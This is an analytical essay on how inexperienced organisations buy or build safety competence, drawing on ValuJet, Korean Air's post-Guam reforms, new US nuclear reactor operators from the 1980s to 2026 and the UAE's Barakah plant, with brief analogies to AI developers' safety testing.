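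ValuJet fits the FAA officials' explanation well, but they already knew about ValuJet when they offered it, so the case is not an independent test. Comparing growth rates with incident rates across all 79 airlines would have been a better test. The FAA promised to supervise airlines more closely during their first five years and, GAO later reported, created a national team to help local offices review new carriers. In 2005 GAO published a second report titled *Aviation Safety*, on FAA inspections of airlines outside the group of old "legacy" carriers. GAO found that 77 per cent of inspection activities for these airlines still came from a standard programme that was not based on risk. The report covered the quality of inspection, so it does not show whether newer airlines still go through a bad second and third year.

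### Korean Air before its reforms

Korean Air, by contrast, was an old airline with a large fleet, long operating experience and a terrible safety record. Founded by the state in 1948 and privatised in 1969, it had 116 aircraft and about 1,600 flight crew when one of its Boeing 747s flew into a hill on Guam in August 1997. Jeziorski and Learmount, writing in *Flight International*, put the death toll at 229 and counted 11 serious accidents at the airline between 1990 and early 1999. Half a century of flying had not given the airline safety competence, so it set out to buy that competence from outside.

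Korean Air had been buying parts of its safety competence for years. NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), the report on the Guam crash, describes two large purchases the airline had already made. The first was foreign pilots, of whom it employed 167 in 1997, mostly through leasing companies. They made up 69 of the 128 captains on its older 747s, which included the aircraft lost on Guam.

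The second was a course in crew resource management, which teaches cockpit crews to share information, question one another and divide the work. Korean Air had run such training since 1986, and by 1997 it was using a four-day programme adapted from one at United Airlines. The course taught first officers and flight engineers to challenge a captain when they saw a danger. The airline's director of academic training testified that it had been difficult to teach some of them to do this. Instructors didn't grade the sessions, and the company kept no records of the programme.

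Pilots also spent many hours in simulators, but they practised a narrow set of tasks. The ten standard sessions for the 747 included 31 landing approaches, 23 of them to the same runway in Seoul using the same type of guidance. None resembled the approach at Guam, where part of the guidance system was out of service. The radio beacon that measured distance there was not at the airport, so pilots had to count down the distance to the beacon, fly past it and count up again. Instructors could not vary the scenarios, and the final test used approaches that pilots had already rehearsed. A pilot could therefore pass every test without practising the skill needed on Flight 801. AI developers run a similar risk when they judge a model or a safety team by tests whose contents are familiar.

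After the Guam crash, an internal audit confirmed that the airline's problems went beyond that one landing approach. One of its foreign 747 captains wrote the report, and its contents became public in 1999. According to Jeziorski and Learmount, the captain praised maintenance but described crews who regularly disregarded checklists, skipped speed and altitude checks and ignored Boeing's operating manual. Former military pilots, about 60 per cent of flight crew, had elite status, which destroyed morale among the foreigners and the graduates of the company's own flying school. The airline had hired 167 outsiders, but they evidently had little influence over how it flew.

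Korean Air's regulator could not make up for the airline's weaknesses either. The NTSB found systemic problems in Korean Air's operations and pilot training and judged the Korean Civil Aviation Bureau's oversight ineffective, according to conclusions reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

### What Korean Air bought after 1998

The South Korean government was the first to punish Korean Air. In October 1998, after seven accidents and incidents, it ordered the airline to suspend 138 domestic flights a week for six months and raised the qualifications for captains of large aircraft. The airline said it would spend more than $100 million on safety. In April 1999 one of its aircraft crashed at Shanghai, and the airline's president resigned under government criticism. Delta, Air France and Air Canada had suspended their code-share agreements with Korean Air, which let the airlines sell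 seats on each other's flights, and the US Defense Department had banned its personnel from flying with the airline. Jeziorski, writing from Seoul that year, put the cost of the enlarged reform programme at $200 million.

Its most unusual element was a five-year contract with FlightSafety Boeing, a training company. Korean Air had already used outsiders to fly its aircraft and write its courses, and now it also let them decide whether its pilots were good enough. FlightSafety Boeing would conduct all simulator training, check every crew's proficiency every six months, and run new captains' training and check flights. Jeziorski considered the extent of this outsourcing unprecedented.

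Korean Air's contract gave the contractor power over the airline's own staff, whereas ValuJet's representatives in Miami had no power over ValuJet's contractor. Korean Air could leave the contract after two years, and its new president, Shim Yi-Taek, said the airline's own instructors might then gradually take over. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly lets first-time reactor builders rely on outsiders temporarily.

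From January 1999, Korean Air also required pilots to have five years, 4,000 hours and 350 landings with the company before becoming captains, up from three years and 3,000 hours. Military or other outside experience no longer shortened the wait, according to the NTSB. The change removed one of the privileges of former military pilots and treated flying experience at Korean Air as something that experience elsewhere could not replace. The airline did not apply this principle consistently, since it planned to keep hiring foreigners directly as captains.

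Korean Air replaced its cockpit teamwork course, which was based on United's, with one developed with Delta and the University of Texas. The new course included an observation flight and yearly refreshers, some of which pilots and cabin crew took together. Both courses drew on an American airline's training, so the course material alone is unlikely to explain much of what followed.

At the start of 2000 this still existed mostly as plans. In January Korean Air appointed David Greenberg, a former head of flight operations at Delta, to run its flight operations and safety, which made him the highest-ranking foreigner in the company's history. Aviation Week's *Korean Air named former Delta Air Lines Vice President for Operations* reported that the airline had another safety incident the same week, when a 747 freighter was landing at Kuala Lumpur. Greenberg told Ionides, in an interview for *Airline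 Business*, that people who had studied the airline's problems mostly agreed about them, but "very little implementation had taken place by the time I arrived". Nearly two and a half years had passed since the Guam crash, and Korean Air had spent much of that time commissioning studies of its problems.

Greenberg hired George Snyder, who had been in charge of safety and regulatory compliance at US Airways, to run corporate safety. Each of the nine aircraft types got a Korean chief pilot, and the types that flew abroad also got a foreign pilot as deputy. The deputies could pass on what they knew by working alongside people who would stay. A new unit monitored the quality of the instructors and of the pilots who tested other pilots. The airline also replaced four of its five operations vice-presidents, according to Aviation Week's *Korean Air Hires Former US Airways VP During Further Restructuring*.

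Greenberg did not bring an intact team from Delta, but unlike the foreign captains of 1997, he had the authority to change the managers. A senior executive who can rebuild the surrounding organisation and bring in at least a few people with the same background is in a better position than a leased pilot or an analyst in Groysberg and colleagues' study who moved alone.

### Why the record improved

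Ionides counted five Korean Air hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair, between August 1997 and early 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *What Successful Flight Crews and Your Board Members Have in Common* puts the airline's crash rate from 1988 to 1998 at 17 times that of United Airlines. United's rate was 0.27 per million departures, which implies about 4.6 per million for Korean Air. The comparison comes from a post about Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* and is not an official statistic, but it agrees with other evidence that Korean Air was far more dangerous than its American partners.

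Korean Air then had no fatal crashes from 2000 to 2019. Some improvement was likely even without reforms, because companies tend to start them after an unusually bad run, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if only Guam and Shanghai are counted as fatal crashes in the 1990s, which is generous to the old Korean Air, an unchanged rate of two a decade would give about a 2 per cent chance of twenty years without one.

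It is much harder to tell which change caused the improvement. New equipment is one possible cause. Korean Air committed to fitting all its aircraft by the end of 2003 with an enhanced warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map. In a simulation of the Guam flight, this system gave a first warning about 60 seconds before impact and an order to pull up about 45 seconds before. An airline can buy such a system and benefit quickly, even if its crews work together no better than before. The company also stopped accepting some risks. For instance, it banned night operations on wet runways at three Korean airports. Such a rule reduces accidents from the day it takes effect, and following it requires much less skill than landing safely in those conditions.

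Pressure from partners and governments clearly mattered too, but it explains why Korean Air wanted to improve better than how it was able to. The airline had strong reasons to improve after the Guam crash, yet its aircraft kept crashing for more than two years. Suspended code-shares could persuade its managers to give outsiders control over training, but pilots still needed someone to teach them to fly unfamiliar approaches. The pressure probably worked because the airline could buy the missing skills from outsiders. Delta had a particular reason to help, since it had sold seats on Korean Air's flights and presumably wanted to do so again.

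The best-known explanation is national culture. ABC News' *Korean Air upgrades service, image* reports that Gladwell attributed crashes to Koreans' deference towards elders and superiors, which kept a co-pilot from speaking up when the captain made a fatal error. Testimony from the airline's training director and the company's later emphasis on teaching young pilots to speak up both support part of this account.

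Other evidence fits the deference explanation less well. The internal audit described flight engineers who refused to obey captains and dispatchers who argued with them about fuel, which does not suggest excessive deference. A military hierarchy within the airline could have silenced junior pilots regardless of the wider culture. American crews must also have had some trouble with silence in the cockpit, since United had developed a course that Korean Air could adapt. And the airline's record changed within a few years, much faster than national culture normally does. Deference may have made some accidents more likely, but poor simulator training and ignored checklists were also problems, and the company could fix those without changing its employees' culture.

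## First-time reactor operators in the United States, in the 1980s and in 2026

New nuclear reactors in the United States in the early 1980s had their worst months at the start, unlike the new airlines of the early 1990s, which did well in their first year and had most of their incidents later. Many of these reactors belonged to electricity companies that had never run one. Such a company could buy a reactor from an experienced manufacturer and hire an engineering firm to design the rest of the plant, but it had to operate the plant itself.

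The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, had promised to monitor new plants closely for two years, especially those of inexperienced companies. It lacked the resources to watch everything at every plant, so its staff looked for early signs of where trouble was most likely.

### Nineteen new reactors

NRC (1986) examined 19 reactors that received operating licences between 1983 and 1985. Companies new to commercial nuclear power ran eight of them. Operators had to telephone the NRC within one or four hours of a reportable event, and the study counted these reports up to the end of 1985. The reactors fell into two groups of similar size, one averaging more than eight events a month and the other about three. Five of the newcomers' eight reactors were in the group with more events, and the other three were close to it.

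This gap in total events closed within about a year. Every reactor that had operated that long was down to roughly three events a month. About half of all events were activations of engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling, and these became less frequent after four to eight months. Another quarter were activations of the reactor protection system, which stops the chain reaction when a measurement leaves its permitted range. Some reactors averaged one of these a month and others about 2.5, but these rates hardly changed as the operators gained experience.

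If both findings held exactly, protection-system events would have made up most of what the weaker reactors still reported after a year. A company could therefore reach a normal total and still have more than twice as many of these events as its peers. The study did not identify root causes. One possible explanation is that staff can quickly correct a wrongly set instrument that keeps triggering a safety feature, whereas avoiding shutdowns depends on how well people maintain and run the whole plant. The count of protection-system events also included signals that did not move any control rods, which were not real shutdowns.

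The make of reactor complicates the comparison between new and experienced companies. Five of the seven General Electric reactors were in the group with more events. Newcomers ran four of those seven but only four of the twelve reactors from other manufacturers, so the design could explain some of the apparent effect of inexperience. This can be partly checked for protection-system events, because the study names the seven reactors with the higher rate. The table shows how many reactors of each kind were among them.

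| Manufacturer | Run by newcomers | Run by experienced companies |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Others | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

Newcomers did worse with both kinds of reactor, so General Electric's design does not explain this gap. If experience made no difference, the chance that newcomers would run at least six of the seven high-rate reactors would be about 0.6 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the NRC's staff noticed the pattern only after looking at the data.

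### Experience on the same site

The two reactors with the worst first-year records were Callaway 1 in Missouri, owned by a newcomer, and Byron 1 in Illinois, owned by Commonwealth Edison, which had been running large reactors since 1970. But Byron 1 was the first reactor on its site, and that may have mattered more than the company's experience elsewhere. The next table groups the study's first-year rankings by the experience of the owner and the site.

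| Owner and site | Above average | Average | Below average | Too early to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Experienced company, first reactor on the site | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Experienced company, further reactor on the site | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Experienced companies did well mainly when they added a reactor to a site they already ran. When they opened a new site, their first year was much like a newcomer's, although three of those four reactors had the lower rate of protection-system events. At Diablo Canyon in California, the NRC ranked the second reactor among the best of the 19 and its older twin below average. It thought the second had benefited from the first one's start-up. The surgeons Huckman and Pisano studied likewise benefited from recent practice only at the hospital where they had gained it.

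However, the groups are very small, and a second reactor has advantages besides experienced staff. For example, it may share equipment that already works. Shoreham in New York, the only newcomer's reactor to rank above average, did not have permission to run at anywhere near 15 per cent of full power, so it had few chances to go wrong.

Designing a plant in-house did not obviously help a newcomer either. At five of the reactors, the owner had also served as architect and engineer. Four of these, all owned by experienced companies, were in the group with fewer events. The fifth, Fermi 2 in Michigan, was owned by a newcomer and had one of the poorest records.

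The NRC found that about two months of reports were enough to suggest which reactors would keep having many events. According to the study's dates, 14 of the 19 reactors had not yet started their first chain reaction by then. The early reports therefore probably reflected how carefully staff tested equipment and followed procedures, habits that would matter just as much once the reactor was running.

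The evidence for this early warning is fairly rough, because the NRC's staff relied largely on graphs of running totals, in which a bad start raises every later figure. Still, it suggests that an AI developer's minor failures during testing could give some indication of how it will handle a released model, provided that someone outside the company receives the reports.

### Pooled experience after Three Mile Island

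First-time operators in the 1980s had much more help than earlier ones. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), every American company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985 INPO had a yearly budget of $44 million and over 400 employees.

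INPO sent members information about events at one another's plants, accredited their training programmes, helped them fix recurring faults and evaluated plants on site. The industry calls an inspection of a plant by experienced staff from other operators a peer review. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body, now conducts peer reviews of new reactors before they start, including those of states new to nuclear power. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes these reviews as assessments of a new unit's readiness to operate.

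The NRC, the government's regulator, also required redesigned control rooms and more training, and inspected plants more closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* reports that the agency expanded its own programme for telling operators about events at other plants.

Much of the new training equipment was for sale to anyone. American nuclear companies had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. The number of operating plants grew by only 66 per cent in the decade after the accident, so there were about three and a half times as many simulators per plant. The number of training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989.

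Sharing was probably easier for these companies than it would be for AI developers. Most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, and an accident at any plant threatened public acceptance of all of them. AI developers also have an interest in preventing accidents at other companies, but they compete for the same customers.

Companies new to running reactors had more events than experienced operators despite belonging to INPO. All eight reactors in the 1986 study belonged to companies that had been INPO members for about three years or longer when they received their licences. The newcomers might have done even worse without INPO, but there was no similar group outside it to compare them with.

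### Fewer unplanned outages

David and colleagues tested whether plants ran more safely after these reforms. They followed 47 plants, all in commercial operation before 1976, until 1991. The data covered 5,349 operating periods, each lasting from one restart to the next shutdown. The researchers estimated the risk that a period would end in an unplanned outage. More than 70 per cent of these outages began with a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor. A scram at high power strains equipment and can turn one malfunction into several.

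Their model has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage at time t after a restart, if the plant has run until then. The baseline h₀(t) is the same for every plant. The number a differs by plant and by period, and bx adjusts for circumstances such as the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. A planned shutdown ends the observation without counting as a failure. Measuring risk only while a plant is running is fairer than counting outages per calendar year, because a plant that is closed for repairs cannot have an unplanned outage.

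Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–1985 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–1991. About three-fifths of the fall therefore came after 1985, more than six years after the accident. The average operating period lengthened from 26 days to 53.

David and colleagues think this timing suggests that the reforms caused the improvement. Plants usually improve quickly when they are young and more slowly later, but these plants improved faster in their second decade. Rebuilding control rooms and training programmes took years, which would explain the delay. But the study has no comparison group of plants that did not go through the reforms, so it cannot prove that the reforms caused the improvement. It also cannot separate the effect of INPO's help from the effect of the NRC's threats. In the late 1980s, the NRC's closer monitoring led to shutdowns lasting several years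 at plants it considered unsafe, which gave other weak operators a strong reason to improve.

Risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest before the accident. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 had a statistically significant fall, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The contrast is smaller in percentage terms. The published estimates average a fall of about 58 per cent for the highest-risk group, excluding one plant that did not run after 1985, and roughly 40 per cent for the lowest-risk group. Some of the remaining difference probably arose because unusually good or bad luck in the early results did not last. That can't explain the fall across the whole sample, though, because the sample was not chosen for its bad results.

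The estimates also make Byron 1's poor start less surprising. Commonwealth Edison was an experienced operator but not an especially good one. All six of its reactors in the sample had above-average outage risk, both before the accident and after 1985. More generally, reactors on the same site under the same company had similar risks in ten of eleven cases, which suggests that management matters, although most of these reactors also shared a design.

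Fewer outages also saved the 27 plants with significant improvements a total of about $48 million a year in replacement power, slightly more than INPO's entire budget in 1985. An AI developer has a weaker financial incentive to run a safety test that delays a product and prevents a failure that might never have cost the developer anything.

The gains continued after the period David and colleagues studied. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and reported a nearly tenfold reduction by 2007.

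A plant with few outages can still have a major accident. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants before 1979. But years of smooth running had not exposed a flaw in one of its cooling-system valves, and the same flaw played a major part in the accident at the reactor next door.

### Reactor start-ups in 2026

The United States gained a new group of inexperienced reactor builders in 2025. In May, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to speed up testing of new reactor designs, and in August the department chose 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program. The goal was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026), and four did.

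Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first to reach criticality, on 4 June, at Idaho National Laboratory. According to the Department of Energy, it was the 53rd reactor built at the Idaho site since 1951, and Antares' chief executive, Jordan Bramble, credited experts from across the department and its laboratories with speeding up the work. Two other companies' reactors also reached criticality at the laboratory, Deployable Energy's on 1 July (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*) and Aalo Atomics' early on 4 July (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*).

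Valar Atomics relied less on a laboratory site. Its Ward 250 reactor, which reached criticality in mid-June, was flown to Utah (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). The reactor runs on TRISO fuel, which consists of small uranium particles with protective coatings (Patel, *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*, 2026).

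All four companies relied on the Department of Energy for their safety review. A company first agrees with the department on the design's safety requirements and how to analyse them. It then submits preliminary and final safety analyses for construction and operation. World Nuclear News says many parts of this process are similar to the NRC's.

By early August a fifth company, Oklo, had started a low-power test reactor called Groves on private land in Texas. Oklo said it had made every component, including the fuel, or bought it commercially, and had developed its operating programmes in-house. Oklo still used the department's safety review. But if the company's account is accurate, Groves is better evidence of what a new company can do for itself than a test at a laboratory with decades of experience.

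### What a test at zero power shows

The Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo tests were "zero-power" demonstrations, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test checks whether the core behaves as the designers calculated and whether the controls can start and stop the reaction. It also shows that the company, with whatever help it had, can obtain fuel, assemble a reactor, prepare procedures and satisfy a reviewer. Doing this in less than a year is a substantial achievement for a new company, and it requires care, because mishandling a reactor's start-up can cause a dangerous surge in power.

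The Department of Energy went further and said that Mark-0's test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". A test at zero power cannot establish that, because the cooling system has almost no heat to remove, little radioactive waste builds up in the fuel, and equipment does not have to withstand months of heat and radiation. A shutdown is also much gentler than the scrams at high power that worried David and colleagues. The operators get little practice with the maintenance, shift changes and unexpected faults of a working power plant.

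The reactors of the 1980s had the most events in the four months after each new milestone, such as the first chain reaction or permission to run at full power. At a typical reactor, the protection system activated most often in the third month after full-power permission, about 3.3 times per thousand hours of running. If the start-ups follow the same pattern, many of their events will come when they raise the power. After Three Mile Island, NRC investigators recommended a detailed review of every unplanned disturbance in a reactor's first year, according to NRC's *Task I.G*. A short test at zero power would produce very little to review.

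Supporters of the programme have mostly defended its speed. Ted Garrish, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, said that sceptics had doubted the programme could achieve criticality in less than a year. The tests showed that it could, but they do not show whether the Department of Energy should approve the safety of reactors it is also trying to finish by a political deadline. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the same agency was promoting and regulating nuclear power. A reviewer with this conflict of interest can still do careful work, and these tests produce so little heat and radioactivity that a mistake would do limited harm. The conflict will matter more if the department authorises reactors to run at substantial power.

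The companies also argue that they gained much more than a physics result. Bramble said Antares now understood regulation and its supply chain far better, and had built camaraderie with the department and the Idaho laboratory. Oklo said Groves had produced procedures, training programmes and organisational skills that would reduce risk at every later Oklo facility, including its power plants.

Both claims are plausible, especially for skills such as buying components and preparing safety documents. But Antares' ties to the Idaho laboratory will be less useful at a remote military base, one possible site for its reactors. Oklo's procedures for a low-power test reactor may also need major revision before they suit a power plant. Most of the experienced companies that opened new sites in the 1980s had a below-average first year, even though they already had staff who had run full-size power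 reactors.

Deep Fission, another company in the programme, has a harder goal. It plans to place a reactor in a mile-deep borehole in Kansas and wants to run it commercially under an NRC licence. The company said the project is "not designed as a one-time criticality test", and in August 2026 it announced the first of the department's safety approvals. To operate commercially, it will have to remove heat reliably, recover from unplanned shutdowns and keep trained crews on duty for years.

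## The Barakah plant: a state buys a nuclear programme

The Barakah plant is one of the most direct tests of how much safety competence a newcomer can buy. The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry when it published its nuclear energy policy in April 2008. By September 2024 it had four large reactors in commercial operation at Barakah, on the coast of Abu Dhabi. The American reactor start-ups of 2026 could draw on a government department with decades of experience. The Emirates had no equivalent, but it had money, and it bought a design, a builder, operators, managers and much of a regulator's expertise from abroad.

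### What the Emirates bought

The government started by setting up a regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), in September 2009, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's profile *United Arab Emirates* (2022). The cabinet appoints FANR's board, whose members must be Emirati, but FANR filled senior posts with expatriates while it trained local staff. More than 60 FANR employees and three international consulting firms reviewed the first application to build reactors.

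In December 2009 the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) chose a consortium led by Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors of a Korean design, the APR1400, and help operate them. South Korea's regulator had approved the design in 2002, but none was running when the Emirates placed the order. The first, Shin-Kori 3 in South Korea, was to serve as the reference plant, where Emirati crews could watch the same kind of reactor operate.

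Nawah Energy, the company that would run Barakah, was founded only in May 2016. ENEC owns 82 per cent of it and KEPCO 18 per cent, so the builder has a stake in how the plant performs after construction. Two months later ENEC signed an agreement with Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), the KEPCO subsidiary that runs South Korea's reactors. *Agreement assures Korean expert support for UAE plant operations* (World Nuclear News, 2016) reports that KHNP would send 400 experts, including control-room operators, and support the plant until 2030. The IAEA profile puts the number of experts at over 300.

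Unlike the foreign captains whom Korean Air leased in the 1990s, these recruits came from a single company, so many of them presumably shared routines already. They also had to pass FANR's exams before they could operate anything at Barakah, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Emirates therefore did not assume that the recruits' experience would transfer.

### A finished reactor without a ready crew

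ENEC planned to start the first reactor, unit 1, in 2017. In May of that year it postponed the start to 2018, partly to allow for "a reinforcement of operational proficiency for plant personnel", in words quoted by The National. The president of South Korea and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi celebrated the completion of construction in March 2018, but the reactor still had no licence and no fuel.

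That month De Clercq reported for Reuters that training delays had pushed the start to 2019 and that FANR had refused to give Nawah a licence. One unnamed source said that the roughly 1,800 people Nawah had recruited for the first two reactors lacked nuclear experience. FANR said only that it was reviewing the application. In May 2018 Nawah postponed fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020, citing its operators' readiness and the regulator's approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*. FANR issued the licence in February 2020. Nawah loaded the fuel in March, two years after the completion ceremony, and started the reactor at the end of July.

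The original timetable looks implausible in retrospect. FANR certified the first 15 control-room operators in July 2019, after a three-year course. If the course ran without a break, they began it around the middle of 2016, about a year before they were supposed to have a reactor to run. Construction had started in 2012, four years before the Emirates set up Nawah, the company that would operate the plant.

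South Korea caused part of the delay. A scandal over faked safety certificates held up Shin-Kori 3, the reference plant, from 2013 to December 2016, according to MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy. FANR could not license Nawah until Nawah's operators had spent enough time observing that reactor. This strengthens the case that experience was the bottleneck, because the Emirates could pay for any amount of time at the plant but still had to wait for the reactor to run.

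Construction defects are a more serious rival explanation. ENEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that inspectors found voids in the concrete of unit 3 and minor ones in unit 2, but says that units 1 and 4 had none. A critic quoted by Power Technology alleged cracked concrete in all four containment buildings and faulty safety relief valves. Repairs could have taken up some of the two years, and a company has an incentive to attribute a delay to careful training rather than to repairs.

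A comparison with unit 3 suggests that much of the wait at unit 1 arose because it was the first. ENEC finished building unit 3 in November 2021 and started it about ten months later, in September 2022, whereas unit 1 took 28 months from completion to start-up. Unit 3 had the same design and an acknowledged concrete problem, but its operating company had already started two reactors. The comparison is rough, because ENEC may have used "complete" more loosely in 2018, and a regulator needs less time to review a design it has licensed before.

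### How the operators spent the time

The operators' course combined classroom work with practice in South Africa, South Korea, the United States and the Emirates, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*. FANR inspected the programme throughout and planned to check Nawah's refresher training every two years. Korean Air's old teamwork course, by contrast, was not graded and left no records.

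Nawah also had two full-scale control-room simulators on site. Nawah's chief executive, Mark Reddemann, told Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) that trainees took part in the hot functional tests of units 1 and 2, which run a plant's systems at operating temperature before fuel is loaded. Trainees could control some systems, start the turbine and check their written procedures against real equipment. A crew that arrived after start-up would have missed this chance to make mistakes at low risk.

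Nawah also had to ensure that staff from more than 40 countries could understand one another in an emergency, so it adapted an aviation English test for nuclear work. By October 2018 it had tested about 90 per cent of its staff, and around 55 per cent had reached the required level, according to ENEC's *Nawah Energy Company Establishes World’s First Nuclear Language Proficiency Standards* (2018). About 39 to 45 per cent of those tested fell short, depending on whether the 55 per cent refers to all staff or only to those tested. If the reactor had started in 2017, many of its staff would have worked below a standard that Nawah soon considered necessary.

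Meanwhile, FANR reviewed a 14,000-page licence application. It made more than 185 inspections over five years and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*.

### What outside reviewers criticised

In September 2017, when Nawah still expected to load fuel the following year, the IAEA sent a team to review how it would run the plant. The visitors praised its leadership training and its relations with emergency services. They also raised 21 issues, 10 of them as recommendations and 11 as milder suggestions. The IAEA considered four matters the most significant:

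- Managers needed to be more effective when they went out to watch and correct work.
- Nawah needed to oversee its maintenance contractors better.
- It had yet to finish its surveillance programme, the schedule of regular checks on equipment, and the procedures for carrying it out.
- It needed tighter control over design changes that the builder made during construction, so that manuals and training matched the plant.

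The last point shows how an organisation can train hard and still be unprepared. If a contractor reroutes a pipe and nobody updates the simulator or the manual, operators train on a layout that no longer matches the plant. The criticism of contractor oversight is similar to that of ValuJet's weak oversight of its repair company in Miami. A Korean firm was to do most of Barakah's maintenance, and the Emirates had found it easier to buy that work than to judge its quality. At Barakah, however, outsiders pointed out the weakness before the plant had any fuel.

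A second IAEA team visited in 2018 to review the whole national programme. According to the IAEA, the team's leader said that "some work remains to be done", and the team told Nawah to complete its arrangements for operational readiness. It also wanted the government to approve and carry out plans for radioactive waste. The government had invited both IAEA teams and could have ignored their advice, whereas FANR could prevent the reactor from starting.

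WANO, the international operators' association, supplied reviewers who had run plants themselves. Its team spent part of November 2019 at Barakah examining operator performance, maintenance, work planning and emergency preparations, and concluded that unit 1 was ready to start. ENEC and Nawah announced the result themselves and mentioned no weaknesses, so the announcement is less informative than the IAEA's list or the number of WANO's visits. WANO had already carried out more than 30 support missions and peer reviews, according to Saudi Gazette's *WANO confirms Barakah Unit 1 readiness for startup* (2020). An organisation that only needs a certificate does not usually ask for that many, so WANO was probably teaching as well as inspecting.

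After the 2017 review, Barakah's managers asked the IAEA to return in about 18 months. It returned five years later, in September 2022, and concluded that the plant had resolved every finding, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*. By then two reactors were running. ENEC said it had drawn up a plan to deal with the findings before the 2020 start-up. That may well be true, but the IAEA's confirmation came too late to influence the decision to start.

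### The record since start-up

Each of the first three reactors moved from grid connection to commercial operation faster than the one before, though the fourth was slower again.

| Unit | Connected to the grid | Commercial operation | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2020 | April 2021 | 8 |
| 2 | September 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| 3 | October 2022 | February 2023 | 4 |
| 4 | March 2024 | September 2024 | 6 |

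The four reactors together generate about 40 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the country's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates*. That is roughly 85 per cent of what they would produce at full power all year. Such output would be hard to achieve if the reactors broke down often, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of rare accidents, as Three Mile Island showed.

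Barakah has had unplanned shutdowns, including a trip at Unit 1 on 22 February 2024. ENEC's *Update on Unit 1 Operations* (2024) gave neither a cause nor a severity rating because staff were still investigating. A single trip after three years of commercial operation is unremarkable. Comparing Barakah with the American newcomers of the 1980s would require a count of every reportable event in each Barakah reactor's first months, like the one the NRC had for its 19 reactors.

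The plant faced a much harder test on 17 May 2026, when a drone hit an electrical generator outside its inner perimeter and started a fire. Unit 3 lost grid power, and emergency diesel generators took over to supply the electricity a reactor needs for cooling even when it is shut down. Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an IAEA team that visited later that year praised the restoration of power and the competence of the operators and FANR. The team also recommended better emergency preparations, more resilient infrastructure and closer coordination between safety and security staff.

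This is better evidence of competence than several quiet years, because the crew did not choose the event or its timing. But the IAEA was partly judging people it had trained. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had already praised the IAEA-trained team on duty, according to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*. Some of the credit also belongs to the diesel generators, which came with the design.

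The Emirates has replaced foreign staff with its own citizens faster in some jobs than in others. About half of Nawah's 2,000 employees were Emirati in 2018. By January 2022, 72 per cent of FANR's 251 employees were Emirati. Around the same time, only 42 of the 123 certified control-room operators, or 34 per cent, were Emirati. Foreigners thus stayed longest in the jobs that require the most reactor experience. By early 2026 the number of certified operators had reached 300, according to Aletihad (2026), and Hamad Al Kaabi, formerly the country's representative at the IAEA, was running FANR.

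The Koreans' departure date has become unclear. The 2016 agreement ran to 2030 because ENEC expected the last reactor to be finished in 2020. ENEC's *Global Operating Experience* now describes the support as covering each reactor's first ten years, which for unit 4 would mean until about 2034. Some purchases have no end date, because a newcomer does not have to learn everything if it can rely on its supplier. The Emirates gave up enriching uranium as a matter of policy, and KEPCO's fuel subsidiary confirmed another six cycles of fuel for Barakah in December 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026).

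### Did money buy the patience?

A sceptic could say that Barakah's caution was a luxury. The plant cost $24.4 billion, according to Reuters, and the government could afford to let part of it stand idle. A state-owned company had agreed to buy all of the plant's available capacity, so it would not lose customers to a rival. Gas-fired power stations, which produced 95 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020, could keep running in the meantime.

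But the wait cost money, so ENEC had good reason to start earlier if it could. The buyer's commitment took effect only once each unit entered commercial operation. Assuming that unit 1 accounted for a quarter of the cost and that capital costs 5 per cent a year, two idle years would have cost about $600 million, not counting the gas that the reactor would have saved.

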